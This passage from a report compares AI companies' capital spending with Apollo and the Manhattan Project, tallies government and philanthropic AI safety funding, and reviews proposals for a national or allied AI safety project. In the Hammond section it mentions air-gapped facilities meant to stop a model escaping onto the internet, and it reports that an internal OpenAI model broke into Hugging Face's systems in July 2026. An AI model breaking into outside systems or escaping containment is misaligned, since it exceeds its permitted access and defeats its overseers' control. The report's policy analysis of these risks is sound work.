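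Totals for the same year vary with the accounting. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, get only $381 billion for 2025 even though they include a fifth company, Oracle, partly because they use Microsoft's and Oracle's financial years, which end in mid-2025 and so miss the latest growth. *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, puts 2025 at nearly half a trillion dollars because it adds new finance leases, which are long rentals that work much like purchases. The totals omit some construction entirely. Meta owns only 20% of two data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that should cost $41 billion, and will lease the buildings once they are ready.

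### OpenAI and Anthropic

Figures for the two best-known AI developers are much less reliable. In April investingLive wrote that OpenAI would spend $100 billion to $125 billion in 2026 and that Anthropic "might be in the $50 billion range". Neither figure comes from audited accounts, and investingLive gave no source or breakdown of the spending by computing, research or other uses.

The economist Brad DeLong guessed a far lower figure for Anthropic, $8 billion, in a list of companies' capital spending (DeLong 2026, *The Gonzo Size of the HyperScaler DataCenter Investment Boom*). Both figures could be roughly right if Anthropic rents most of its computing power, because rent doesn't count as capital spending.

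Adding these sums to the roughly $730 billion that the four large companies plan to spend would also count some spending twice, because AI developers rent computing capacity from those companies. Amazon, for example, builds data centers partly for OpenAI and Anthropic. Wachter and Wachter base their estimate of Amazon's 2027 capital spending partly on the two developers' commitments to use its Trainium chips, with 2 gigawatts of capacity for OpenAI and 5 for Anthropic.

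### Apollo in five months

Dividing each historical program's cost by $730 billion, the middle of the October range, gives the time the four companies need to spend the same amount:

| Benchmark | Cost | Time at the 2026 rate |
|---|---|---|
| All of Apollo, NASA's price index | $309 billion | 5 months |
| All of Apollo, general prices | about $195 billion | 3 months |
| Apollo's peak year | about $42 billion | 3 weeks |
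| All of the Manhattan Project, general prices | about $33 billion | 16 or 17 days |
| All of the Manhattan Project, highest estimate | about $50 billion | 25 days |

Inflation since 2025 would lengthen these times only slightly. A year of capex equals 2.4 Apollo programs or 22 Manhattan Projects, based on the first and fourth rows.

The 2026 total is about 17 times what Apollo spent in its peak year. It equals 2.2% of US GDP, between five and six times the 0.4% that Apollo and the Manhattan Project each reached. The ratio is smaller when measured as a share of GDP because the economy has grown so much since the 1960s.

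The private telecommunications boom of the late 1990s is probably a closer parallel than either program. Wachter and Wachter put the peak of that investment at about 1.5% of GDP, a share that AI capital spending has now passed.

### What the capex total includes

The 2.2% figure divides worldwide spending by US GDP. In one analysis, Epoch AI assumes that about 70% of spending on data center networks is in the United States, which it considers consistent with where the big cloud companies build. Applying that percentage to all capex lowers the figure to 1.5% of GDP.

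Some of the money has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in the third quarter, or 65%, and much of the rest went to warehouses and delivery. AI Frontier, an anonymous website, attributes $558 billion of about $687 billion in capex to AI, or 81%, using percentages it chose itself. The five companies in Wachter and Wachter's data spent $155 billion in 2022, before the boom, and had forecast $755 billion for 2026. If the 2022 figure is a rough measure of non-AI spending, AI's share of the 2026 forecast is 79%. This lends some support to AI Frontier's estimate, although the 2022 figure already included some AI, and ordinary spending may have grown since.

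With both corrections, AI-related capex inside the United States is about 1.2% of GDP, three times Apollo's peak share. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz 2026) gives a more direct and lower estimate of about 0.8% for the first quarter of 2026. It adds up data center construction, networking equipment and the unusual growth in computer purchases, mostly from national statistics. But the four companies spent roughly 60% more in the third quarter than in the first, so the share has probably risen since.

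Unlike NASA, companies also expect their money back. NASA flew each Saturn V once and sold nothing, while a data center can serve paying customers for years. Sales are growing quickly. Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, grew 48% in the year to September, and Google's more than doubled, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026).

It is uncertain whether the returns will cover the cost. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all spent more cash than they brought in during the third quarter, and Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion of market value in one day after its results. Christian Leuz, an accounting scholar whom DeLong quotes from the Financial Times, says the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, since each has to invest when its competitors do. Congress paid for Apollo to get a particular result, but the companies are spending partly out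 of fear of falling behind, so their budgets are weak evidence of what anyone would pay for a public goal.

### The part that pays for research and training

The capital spending forecasts don't separate computers for developing new models from computers for running finished ones. The equipment may not belong to either category when a company buys it. Alphabet expects its servers to last about six years, and the same server could train a model in its first year and run finished models for customers for the next five.

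AI-related capex worldwide is about 80% of $730 billion, or $584 billion. Assuming that between a tenth and half of this supports research and training, the amount is roughly $58 billion to $292 billion. The rapid growth in cloud sales is evidence against a share much above half, and competition to release better models makes a share below a tenth unlikely.

A second rough estimate is based on the developers' spending. If OpenAI and Anthropic spend the $150 billion to $175 billion that investingLive suggests, and half goes to research and training, that is $75 billion to $88 billion before counting Google, Meta or other developers. This is within the range, but it relies on unaudited figures and another assumed fraction.

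The range equals 0.2% to 0.9% of US GDP, so research and training may take anywhere from a smaller share of the economy than Apollo did at its peak to about twice that share. In inflation-adjusted dollars, even $58 billion is more than Apollo's most expensive year. It is also over 60 times the yearly average for Los Alamos and the Manhattan Project's separate research budget. These figures exclude researchers' pay, since salaries aren't capex. Most of this work makes models more capable, and the companies' spending on safety is smaller and has to be considered separately.

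### Claims that AI has outspent Apollo and Manhattan combined

TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo, the ISS* (2026) compares nearly $1.6 trillion of AI investment since 2013 with the combined cost of the Manhattan Project, Apollo and the International Space Station. Al Jazeera's *Visualising AI spending* (February 2026) makes a similar comparison, putting the Manhattan Project at $36 billion, Apollo at $250 billion and the space station at $150 billion in 2024 dollars, a total of $436 billion.

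The arithmetic holds, but the $1.6 trillion is an odd figure to compare with a space program. It is Stanford University's count of worldwide corporate AI investment from 2013 to 2024, which includes mergers and acquisitions, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025). When one company buys another, the money goes to the acquired company's shareholders and doesn't by itself pay for any research or construction.

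The claim would be stronger if it used capex, because the four companies' capex in 2026 alone exceeds the $436 billion. But capex covers construction and equipment, and nobody has a reliable figure for the cost of AI research, so the claim still couldn't show that this research has cost more than the three programs combined.

Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, went further at a conference in August, calling the buildout "the biggest scientific bet our civilization has ever made" (Lightsource 2026). He acknowledged that railroads had cost more, but said they weren't a scientific bet because people already knew how to build them. By that test, much of today's spending isn't a scientific bet either, because engineers know how to build data centers and many of the new ones will run products that customers already use. The scientific bet is that more computing power will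 keep producing much better models.

Some comparisons use better measures but doubtful inputs. Tunguz's *Just how much are we spending on AI?* compares spending as a share of GDP in the peak year and gets 0.9% for the Manhattan Project, 0.7% for Apollo and 1.6% for AI. His Manhattan figure is more than double the Congressional Research Service's. He also counts $500 billion of AI spending in 2024, but the five companies' filings show $226 billion of capex for all purposes. His ranking is still right for 2026.

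DeLong's estimate that the four companies would spend $1.5 trillion in 2026 is implausible. They had spent about $515 billion by the end of September, so they would need to spend nearly twice that in the last three months of the year.

### How large a government "AI Manhattan Project" could get

In a 2025 study for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho calculate how much computing power a budget as large as those of historical programs could buy. All of that computing power would go to building more powerful AI, and none to alignment research or AI security.

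They measured the result by the number of calculations in the largest training run, the process that produces a new model. The basic sum is:

> calculations = money spent on chips × calculations per second per dollar × seconds of training × share of the chips' capacity in use

Berg and Ho assumed that the project would match NASA's peak share of GDP, or $244 billion a year, for three years and spend 80% of it on hardware. They started from the price and speed of Nvidia's H100 chip and assumed newer chips would do 30% more per dollar each year. A 100-day training run using 40% of the chips' capacity would then perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ calculations.

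They tried a second method, which projected Nvidia's sales forward and put most of the AI chips in the United States under one project. That gave the equivalent of 27 million H100s and about 3 × 10²⁹ calculations. Their headline figure, 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027, is between the two estimates. It is about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and 500 times that of the largest model at the time. In an earlier report, Epoch AI had asked whether companies could reach a similar scale by 2030.

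Much of the gain comes from pooling the country's chips under one organization. Berg and Ho expected American spending on AI hardware to average about $230 billion a year even without the project, close to the budget they gave it. Pooling would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power, which they thought would by itself move progress forward by about a year.

Electricity was the other possible limit, but Berg and Ho concluded that chips would hold the project back first. They estimated that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. A power plant of more than 3 gigawatts normally takes about five years to build, but developers already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could invoke the Defense Production Act, as it did for vaccines.

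That conclusion may be too optimistic. The power estimate is based on 40% utilization and seems to reduce the electricity needed in proportion, but chips still draw a good deal of power while waiting for data. If they drew full power the whole time, the project would need about 18 gigawatts, twice the planned gas capacity.

Berg and Ho acknowledge other weaknesses. A war over Taiwan could make a government more willing to start the project while cutting off its supply of chips. So much extra demand could also push up chip prices. Developers also need time for smaller test runs before a very large one, and more money can't entirely remove that need. Berg and Ho neither predict nor recommend the project.

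Private spending has outgrown an Apollo-sized budget of $244 billion. The four companies' planned capital spending for 2026 is three times that amount, though it also covers work abroad and uses other than AI. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the computing capacity of the largest single AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A government that wanted to build AI faster would now gain less from an Apollo-sized budget than in 2025, and relatively more from the power to make companies pool their chips.

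## What governments and philanthropies spend on AI safety

Governments and philanthropies spent roughly $0.4 billion to $0.7 billion on AI safety in 2025, depending mainly on what counts as safety. This excludes AI companies' own safety teams, whose budgets are mostly secret. The total is close to what the Manhattan Project spent on research in an average year, after inflation, and less than a sixth of DARPA's current budget. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together put $0.7 billion into capital expenditure in less than nine hours.

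### UK AISI and the Alignment Project

UK AISI tests frontier models, does its own research and funds outside researchers. According to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, the British government gave it £240 million in 2025, and its annual budget is about £66 million ($88 million). The £240 million would last more than three years at that rate. UK AISI is due to receive another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Spread over three years, that would raise its annual budget by about 60%.

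UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million to pay for alignment research around the world. By early 2026, new contributors had raised the fund to £27 million ($36 million), and UK AISI had chosen the first 60 projects.

Much of the money came from outside UK AISI. The first backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, two British public funders (UK Research and Innovation, and ARIA), the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud division. OpenAI, Microsoft and Australia's AI Safety Institute joined later. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), according to its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. That is nearly half of the money added after the launch and a fifth of the total. UK AISI names the other contributors but doesn't give their amounts, so it is unclear how much of the total came from public funders.

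OpenAI says its grant doesn't influence which projects the fund selects and only pays for more of the proposals that reviewers had already approved. Providing a fifth of the budget doesn't give a company control, but a public program that wanted to fund research AI companies don't welcome would be safer without their money.

Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million. If all £27 million went to the first 60 projects, the average would be £450,000. Researchers may also get computing power and expert advice. OpenAI doesn't quantify the computing power, but for a project near the bottom of the range it could be worth more than the grant.

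The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and then sent full proposals to expert reviewers. About one application in 13 succeeded. The first round of cuts also removed irrelevant or impractical proposals, so the field could not necessarily have used 13 times as much money.

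The winning projects include a good deal of theory:

- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, including what happens when designers make a system forget things.
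- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict what kind of model the training will produce.

OpenAI acknowledges that independent researchers often struggle to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power. That may be one reason the fund favors subjects such as game theory and cryptography. UK AISI planned to open a second round of applications in the summer of 2026.

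### CAISI's budget and the bill to make it permanent

Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, about a ninth of UK AISI's annual budget. The money is part of at least $55 million for AI research and measurement at its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to congressional budget language quoted by Federal Budget IQ. In April 2026, a group of House members asked for more funding in a letter published by ARI (2026), an advocacy group.

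The president's request for fiscal year 2027 would raise CAISI's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million, according to NIST (2026). NIST's starting figure is slightly above the $10 million ceiling in the 2026 budget language. The increase may not all go to safety, since NIST says it would use the money to speed up AI innovation, spread American AI abroad and strengthen the country's lead over foreign competitors.

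The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programs from $844 million to $729 million. It would also cut about $707 million from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the main civilian cyberdefense agency, according to Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026). That cut is about 40 times CAISI's proposed increase, so government spending on security could fall substantially even as CAISI's budget grows.

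None of these changes has taken effect. In early September, Congress passed a stopgap law that keeps agencies at their 2026 funding levels until December 11, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026).

A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would write CAISI into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's version authorized $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. An authorization permits later spending but doesn't provide the money, and the committees that write the annual spending bills can give less.

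Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient". He proposed an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it, admitting that nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. He also proposed and withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's limit on how many specialist technical staff CAISI could hire.

By late November the text had returned to the higher figure, $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), an article in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti. This raised the total authorization from $120 million over six years to $300 million over three. At $100 million a year, CAISI would have slightly more than UK AISI's current £66 million.

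The bill may still expire before Congress passes it. It belongs to a package of AI bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte suggested combining them for a vote in December. He hopes to pass the package before January 3, 2027, when the new Congress begins and unfinished bills expire.

CAISI has broad support, but other parts of the package don't. The original draft would block, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models. A related bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set safety rules for frontier companies. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats will control both chambers in January, so they have less reason to accept a compromise in December.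 Passing the CAISI bill on its own would probably be easier.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) also funds research that could count as AI safety, but its budget categories don't match the term. Its 2027 budget request lists AI and "Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace" among its foundation-wide investments. The first includes research that makes AI more capable, and the second includes ordinary computer security. Their combined total would greatly overstate safety spending, though it does include some safety research.

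### Philanthropies

Private donors give far more than either government institute. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It published 226 grants worth about $400 million in 2025 from the two funds most relevant to AI safety. One of those funds also covers other global catastrophic risks, so the total includes some spending outside AI safety. It also excludes any grants that Coefficient didn't publish.

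Longview Philanthropy, which mostly advises large donors, directed more than $60 million to AI in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, funded by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $35 million. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, gave about $30 million, and Schmidt Sciences announced a $10 million program for academic research on AI safety.

Some of this money pays for things other than alignment research or AI security. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also supports efforts to restrict AI through licensing, liability laws and limits on data centers. Macroscopic supports work on the welfare of AI systems. Many donors also pay for policy groups, courses and conferences. These may reduce the danger from AI, but a research program's budget would not include them.

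The OpenAI Foundation's spending is the hardest to count. The foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, has promised $25 billion for AI resilience and life sciences, including curing diseases. It gave no time frame when it made the commitment in October 2025, according to WTOP. Zaremba writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation planned to put over $1 billion into several programs in the following year and was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience.

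AI resilience has four parts: preventing engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Only model safety is close to alignment research. Zaremba doesn't say how the foundation divides the $130 million, but an even split would give model safety about $33 million, or 0.13% of the $25 billion commitment. Some other foundation grants, such as the $50 million for 163 community nonprofits announced in the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), have nothing to do with safety.

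### The companies' own safety teams

OpenAI says it invests "heavily" in alignment and safety but doesn't say how much. Even an auditor with full access to its accounts would have trouble calculating the amount, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more useful. OpenAI describes its safety work as tightly integrated with building and releasing models.

Computing power alone could make AI companies the largest funders of alignment research. Roughly $58 billion to $292 billion a year of AI-related capital expenditure supports research and training. If the companies used 1% of that computing power for safety, it would be worth $0.6 billion to $2.9 billion, not counting researchers' pay. The 1% is only an illustration, but it means a comparison between public funding and total spending on AI safety could be wrong by several times in either direction.

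### The total, and why estimates differ

The table gives the latest yearly figures. The philanthropy figures are rougher than the government figures because they come from grant lists, announcements and accounts by staff.

| Funder | Amount | Year | What it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £66 million ($88 million) | Current annual budget | Testing, research and grants | Mint |
| CAISI | Up to $10 million | Fiscal 2026 | Model evaluation and standards | Roll Call |
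| Other AI research at NIST | At least $45 million | Fiscal 2026 | Measurement science, only partly about safety | Federal Budget IQ |
| Other national institutes | Unknown | | Canada's and Australia's helped fund the Alignment Project | AI Security Institute |
| NSF | Unknown | | No matching budget category | NSF |
| Coefficient Giving | About $400 million | 2025 | Published grants from two funds | Grant lists |
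| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million | 2025 | Its own grants and donations it directed | Staff account |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $35 million | 2025 | Research, policy and restrictions on AI | Published grants |
| Macroscopic Ventures | About $30 million | 2025 | Misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems | Rough estimate |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | 2025 | Academic safety research | Announcement |
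| Three smaller funds | About $19 million | 2025 | Mostly small or urgent grants | Rough estimate |
| OpenAI Foundation | Over $130 million | 2026, being finalized | Four kinds of AI resilience | Zaremba |
| AI companies' safety teams | Unknown | | | OpenAI |

The known amounts add up to about $0.7 billion, excluding the OpenAI Foundation, which made no safety grants in 2025. The low end of the range is just under $0.4 billion, assuming that half the philanthropic money goes to alignment research and AI security and excluding NIST's other AI work. ARIA's Safeguarded AI program would add a little to either figure.

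Spending is probably rising fast. Longview's published total for AI grew by $177 million in the first half of 2026. If Longview and the OpenAI Foundation gave nothing beyond what they had reported by mid-year, and the other funders roughly matched their 2025 giving, the total for 2026 would be about $0.9 billion. If every funder reached its highest forecast, the total would be about $1.9 billion. Most of the difference depends on Coefficient, which could give as much as $1 billion.

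A looser definition of safety can add more to the total than all of this growth. In September 2026 OpenAI promised $1 billion to help defend essential services such as water utilities and power grids. According to Reuters' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, OpenAI will provide this as subsidized access to its security tools, along with training and technical support. This is AI security in a broad sense because it protects critical systems from attack, but none of it is a research grant, and its value depends on the prices OpenAI sets. Including it would more than double the 2025 total.

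The size of the British package announced in October also depends on what counts as AI safety. It included £120 million for UK AISI, £165 million for biosecurity, £60 million for AI-assisted cyberdefense and £70 million for a center to find security flaws in critical infrastructure. The government could defensibly describe either £120 million or the full £415 million as AI safety funding.

Estimates can also count the same money twice. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes commitments to one American research group from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others. Adding the group's income to its funders' grants would count this money twice. The Alignment Project's money could also be counted twice, because some of it already appears in the budgets of UK AISI and its donors. The funders made the FAR.AI commitments in 2025,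 but the money may pay for several years of work, and it covers workshops and fellowships as well as research.

### The Genesis Mission

The US government's Genesis Mission is a large AI program, but its purpose is to use AI for science. The White House launched it in November 2025 without a defined budget. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, announced that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion. The Energy Department leads the program, which has chosen 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*).

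The $5 billion commitment is about 500 times CAISI's annual budget and larger than DARPA's, although it may cover more than one year. Dividing it by the 278 projects would overstate the size of an average project, because the money also pays for datasets, research facilities and future funding calls (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

The projects use AI to speed up research in fields from biotechnology to nuclear energy. One grant went to Farren Isaacs, a Yale biologist who is developing AI methods for designing synthetic genomes, which could lead to new medicines or better crops. Kratsios told Congress that the goal was to build the world's leading system for AI in science. That goal does not include alignment research or AI security, though some of the 278 projects might produce methods that also help with AI safety.

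Little of the $5 billion appears to be new. Kratsios told Congress that the money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, and that total federal funding for science would fall in 2027. The administration's request would cut the main science agencies by $10.4 billion, or 31%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. The proposed cut is about twice the Genesis commitment.

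Congress may refuse the cuts, as it did the year before. The administration asked for $3.9 billion for NSF in 2026, and Congress provided $8.75 billion, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. But even if NSF keeps its full budget, money it moves to Genesis cannot fund its other research.

In January 2026, for example, Isaacs learned that a federal program he had hoped would renew his grant was ending. He then wrote a proposal for Genesis, as Riddle (2026) reports in *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science*. Fortunately for him, his laboratory already used AI. The historian Patrick McCray told Riddle that the research was worthwhile but that the administration's plan left out large areas of science, including much of the social sciences.

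Kratsios compared Genesis to Vannevar Bush's vision for American science after World War II. Bush wanted the government to expand science funding, while Genesis mostly redirects existing funds. An AI safety mission could be set up the same way, with a total in the billions but very little new money. Some of that total might come from the NSF programs that already support safety research.

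## Proposals for a mission-scale AI safety program

Some people who call for a Manhattan Project for AI want the government to build advanced AI before China does. Others want it to make AI safe. These goals can conflict, because a project that has to finish first has a reason to skip tests, while a safety project must be willing to stop.

### Racing projects and safety projects

In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), as quoted in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025). According to the Greek news site in.gr, the commission gave no specific investment plan. Jacob Helberg, a commission member, suggested easier permits for data centers as one way the government could speed things up.

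Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare a racing project with the opposite policy. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects advanced AI to end in catastrophe on its current path. In their "US National Project", the government races to build advanced AI and then tries to control its development worldwide. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries first build the means to stop dangerous AI development and later use them. Barnett and Scher rate the risks of each:

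| Risk | US National Project | Off Switch and Halt |
|---|---|---|
| Losing control of AI | High | Low |
| Misuse | Low | Low |
| War | High | Low |
| Lasting authoritarian rule or other bad lock-in | High | Medium |

These ratings are the judgment of two people who favor a halt. Even they think a national project would do well at preventing misuse, since fewer organizations would hold dangerous models.

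Some people in the technology industry also oppose a race. Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025) reports that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and two co-authors warned that a race could provoke a preemptive strike by China. They expected countries to sabotage any rival close to winning. Experts at RAND, a policy research institute, called the assumptions behind this theory optimistic, because computing spread across the cloud is hard to find and disable.

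The Manhattan name also appears in proposals for alignment research. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *How Trump can make AI safe*, an opinion column, calls for far more money for neglected approaches to alignment, with many unconventional ones running at once. It gives no budget. It also argues that solving alignment would help the United States stay ahead, and that the best alignment research makes AI more capable. If so, it could be hard to tell from a program's spending whether it was racing or working on safety. (The column's claim that $200 billion went to training AI models in 2024 is implausible. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle spent $226 billion on capex for all purposes that year.)

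A more useful test is what the project would do if its scientists couldn't make the next model safe. A safety project would delay the model, while a racing project would have to decide whether a rival was close enough to justify the risk.

### Hammond's Manhattan Project for AI safety

Samuel Hammond called for a safety project in Politico in May 2023, then added detail in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). He gave it five functions:

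1. Bring together the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to share their plans in confidence, agree on safety rules and avoid an arms race.
2. Build highly secure government data centers with an "air gap", meaning no connection to outside networks, so that a powerful model couldn't escape onto the internet.
3. Compel the companies to work together on safety and alignment, and to train and test risky models in those data centers.
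4. Give academics and other outside scientists places to study the inner workings of large models.
5. Provide computers on which the government can train models for its own use, which would protect sensitive data and limit its dependence on companies.

Officials from the Energy Department or another civilian agency would oversee the project. The companies would do much of the work, and Hammond wanted independent alignment groups to help set research priorities or even run the project. The project could fund outside research through DARPA-style programs, competitions or new organizations, each set up to solve one problem.

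Companies would have to follow different rules depending on the risk of their research:

| Tier | Research | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Uses or extensions of existing models, including almost all commercial products | None beyond the usual |
| Orange | Models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4 | Confidential disclosure, safety tests, outside audits, no release of model weights |
| Red | The largest and most dangerous training runs | Only in secure government data centers, under official oversight |

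The amount of computing power used in a training run could determine its tier. The project would have to lower the limits whenever someone found a more efficient way to train models. The disclosure rules would apply to every AI company under US jurisdiction.

Hammond wanted the government to build models far more powerful than companies could profitably build, so that scientists could study their dangers years before similar models reached the market. Researchers would also deliberately train models to misbehave. He didn't want to slow AI down, and he accepted that the project might create an AI that rapidly improved itself, but he preferred to find out under controlled conditions whether that would happen. If alignment proved extremely hard, he thought the project might at least produce solid evidence for shutting AI development down.

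The plan is a safety project that would move dangerous work into secure buildings, but like a racing project, it would also produce the most powerful models sooner. The case for it depends on the air gap working and on officials being willing to stop.

### What has changed since 2023

Hammond thought "several billion dollars" would be enough. He compared this with $24 billion in 2023 dollars for the Manhattan Project and at most $200 million for training GPT-4. A budget of $5 billion would have paid for 25 training runs at $200 million each. That budget is close to what DARPA spends in a year, so the plan was mission-scale by DARPA's standard, though well below Manhattan or Apollo.

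That budget would no longer put the government ahead of the companies. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) predicted that each generation of frontier models would cost about ten times as much as the last. He put a GPT-6-generation training run at $1 billion to $10 billion, and the computers for it at $10 billion to $100 billion. On those figures, $5 billion would pay for five training runs at most, and possibly less than one, but not for the computers. The full $24 billion equals only 12 days of the capital spending that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta plan for 2026.

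The tiers would also need new limits. By mid-2025, the largest model had used about 20 times as much computation as GPT-4, according to Berg and Ho's figures. A tier for models "incrementally more powerful than GPT-4" would now cover a lot of ordinary commercial work.

The argument for containment became stronger in July 2026, when an internal OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. An air gap is meant to prevent this kind of escape, but it can protect only models in development, because a model has to connect to other systems once customers use it.

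Some of Hammond's research plan would still be affordable. He pointed out that companies have little reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on models that perform worse but are easier to understand. They also have little reason to train models to be dangerous. Scientists can train both kinds at a smaller scale than the largest commercial models, but would still need to check whether the results apply to frontier models.

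### Apollo instead of Manhattan

*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) answered the US-China commission by proposing an open, civilian program modeled on Apollo. Matt Chessen is a fellow at RAND, and Craig Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer. They agree that the United States should lead in AGI, but reject the idea that AGI is a weapon that lets a country win just by having it first. They expect it to be useful in many fields, so the country that applies it most widely would gain the most.

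In their view, secrecy would hinder this, because people adopt technology they trust, and a secret military project would concentrate power and make the public suspicious. They cite nuclear power as a warning. By their count, it has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years, but its association with weapons and the fear of radiation slowed its growth. They also doubt that the United States would win a construction race, because China is adding electricity supply much faster.

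Their program has seven aims:

- spread AI through the economy, partly by educating the public and helping small businesses
- develop civilian uses such as health care and cyberdefense
- fund kinds of AI research that companies neglect
- fund research on safety and security
- collect better data for AI, including records of how experts solve problems
- expand electricity production, especially nuclear power
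- conduct diplomacy with China to prevent a dangerous race

The safety and security work would include protecting models from theft and testing them for threats to national security. Chessen and Martell expect the government to work with companies on this, but they don't say what should happen if a company refuses.

Chessen and Martell cite $100 billion a year for scale, or 0.4% of GDP, a share that Apollo and the Manhattan Project reached only in their peak years. They don't divide the money among their aims. An even split would give safety and security about $14 billion a year, roughly 20 times the known total from governments and philanthropies in 2025. Electricity and data would probably take more than an even share because they require so much construction.

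Even an open, Apollo-style program would need a classified part for AI security, because publishing the details of how a data center protects its models would help attackers.

### An allied project or a "CERN for AI"

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies to gradually bring frontier training together at very secure shared facilities. The partners would start with a pilot project, invest more if it went well, absorb the remaining frontier projects and eventually seek agreements with adversaries.

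He compares this with leaving AI to companies or giving it to one government, and ranks the three options on seven properties:

| Property | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Alliance | One government | Companies |
| Security against theft | One government | Alliance | Companies |
| Safety | Alliance | One government | Companies |
| Avoiding a race | Alliance | Companies | One government |
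| Avoiding war | Alliance | Companies | One government |
| Preventing misuse | Alliance | Companies | One government |
| Feasibility | Companies | One government | Alliance |

The rankings are Belfield's own, and he says experts disagree. The rankings depend heavily on the idea that more partners mean more caution. Allies and investors would want explanations before they paid, making it harder for one leader to make a reckless decision. Yet Belfield expects Washington to make the final decisions, with its partners mostly giving advice and relying on the threat to leave as their main protection.

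The alliance is also partly a racing project. Belfield wants it to have a clear lead over China, which he thinks would give it time for safety work. That holds only if its members use the lead for safety and China doesn't speed up in response.

Belfield expects frontier computing to cost hundreds of billions of dollars in total by 2030, which is one reason to share the cost. He compares the partnership to the Joint Strike Fighter, a US-led warplane program that countries joined in three tiers, according to how much they paid. Higher tiers got earlier access to the plane and more of the work. The plane also became notorious for delays and cost overruns.

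Besides money, allies would bring companies that are essential to making advanced chips (in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan) and cheap electricity (in Canada and France). If the United States excluded them, they might try to build their own project. Belfield cites reports in 2024 that the European Commission was considering spending €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years, or €14 billion to €20 billion a year. The plan was inspired by CERN, the European particle physics laboratory that many countries fund together, and covered AI research in general, not just safety.

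Belfield considers nationalizing the companies very unlikely, because buying them would cost trillions and seizing them would start a long legal fight. He argues that the Defense Production Act mainly lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers'. He therefore wants companies to join because they expect to profit, and also to gain access to advanced chips.

### Safety rules for a central project

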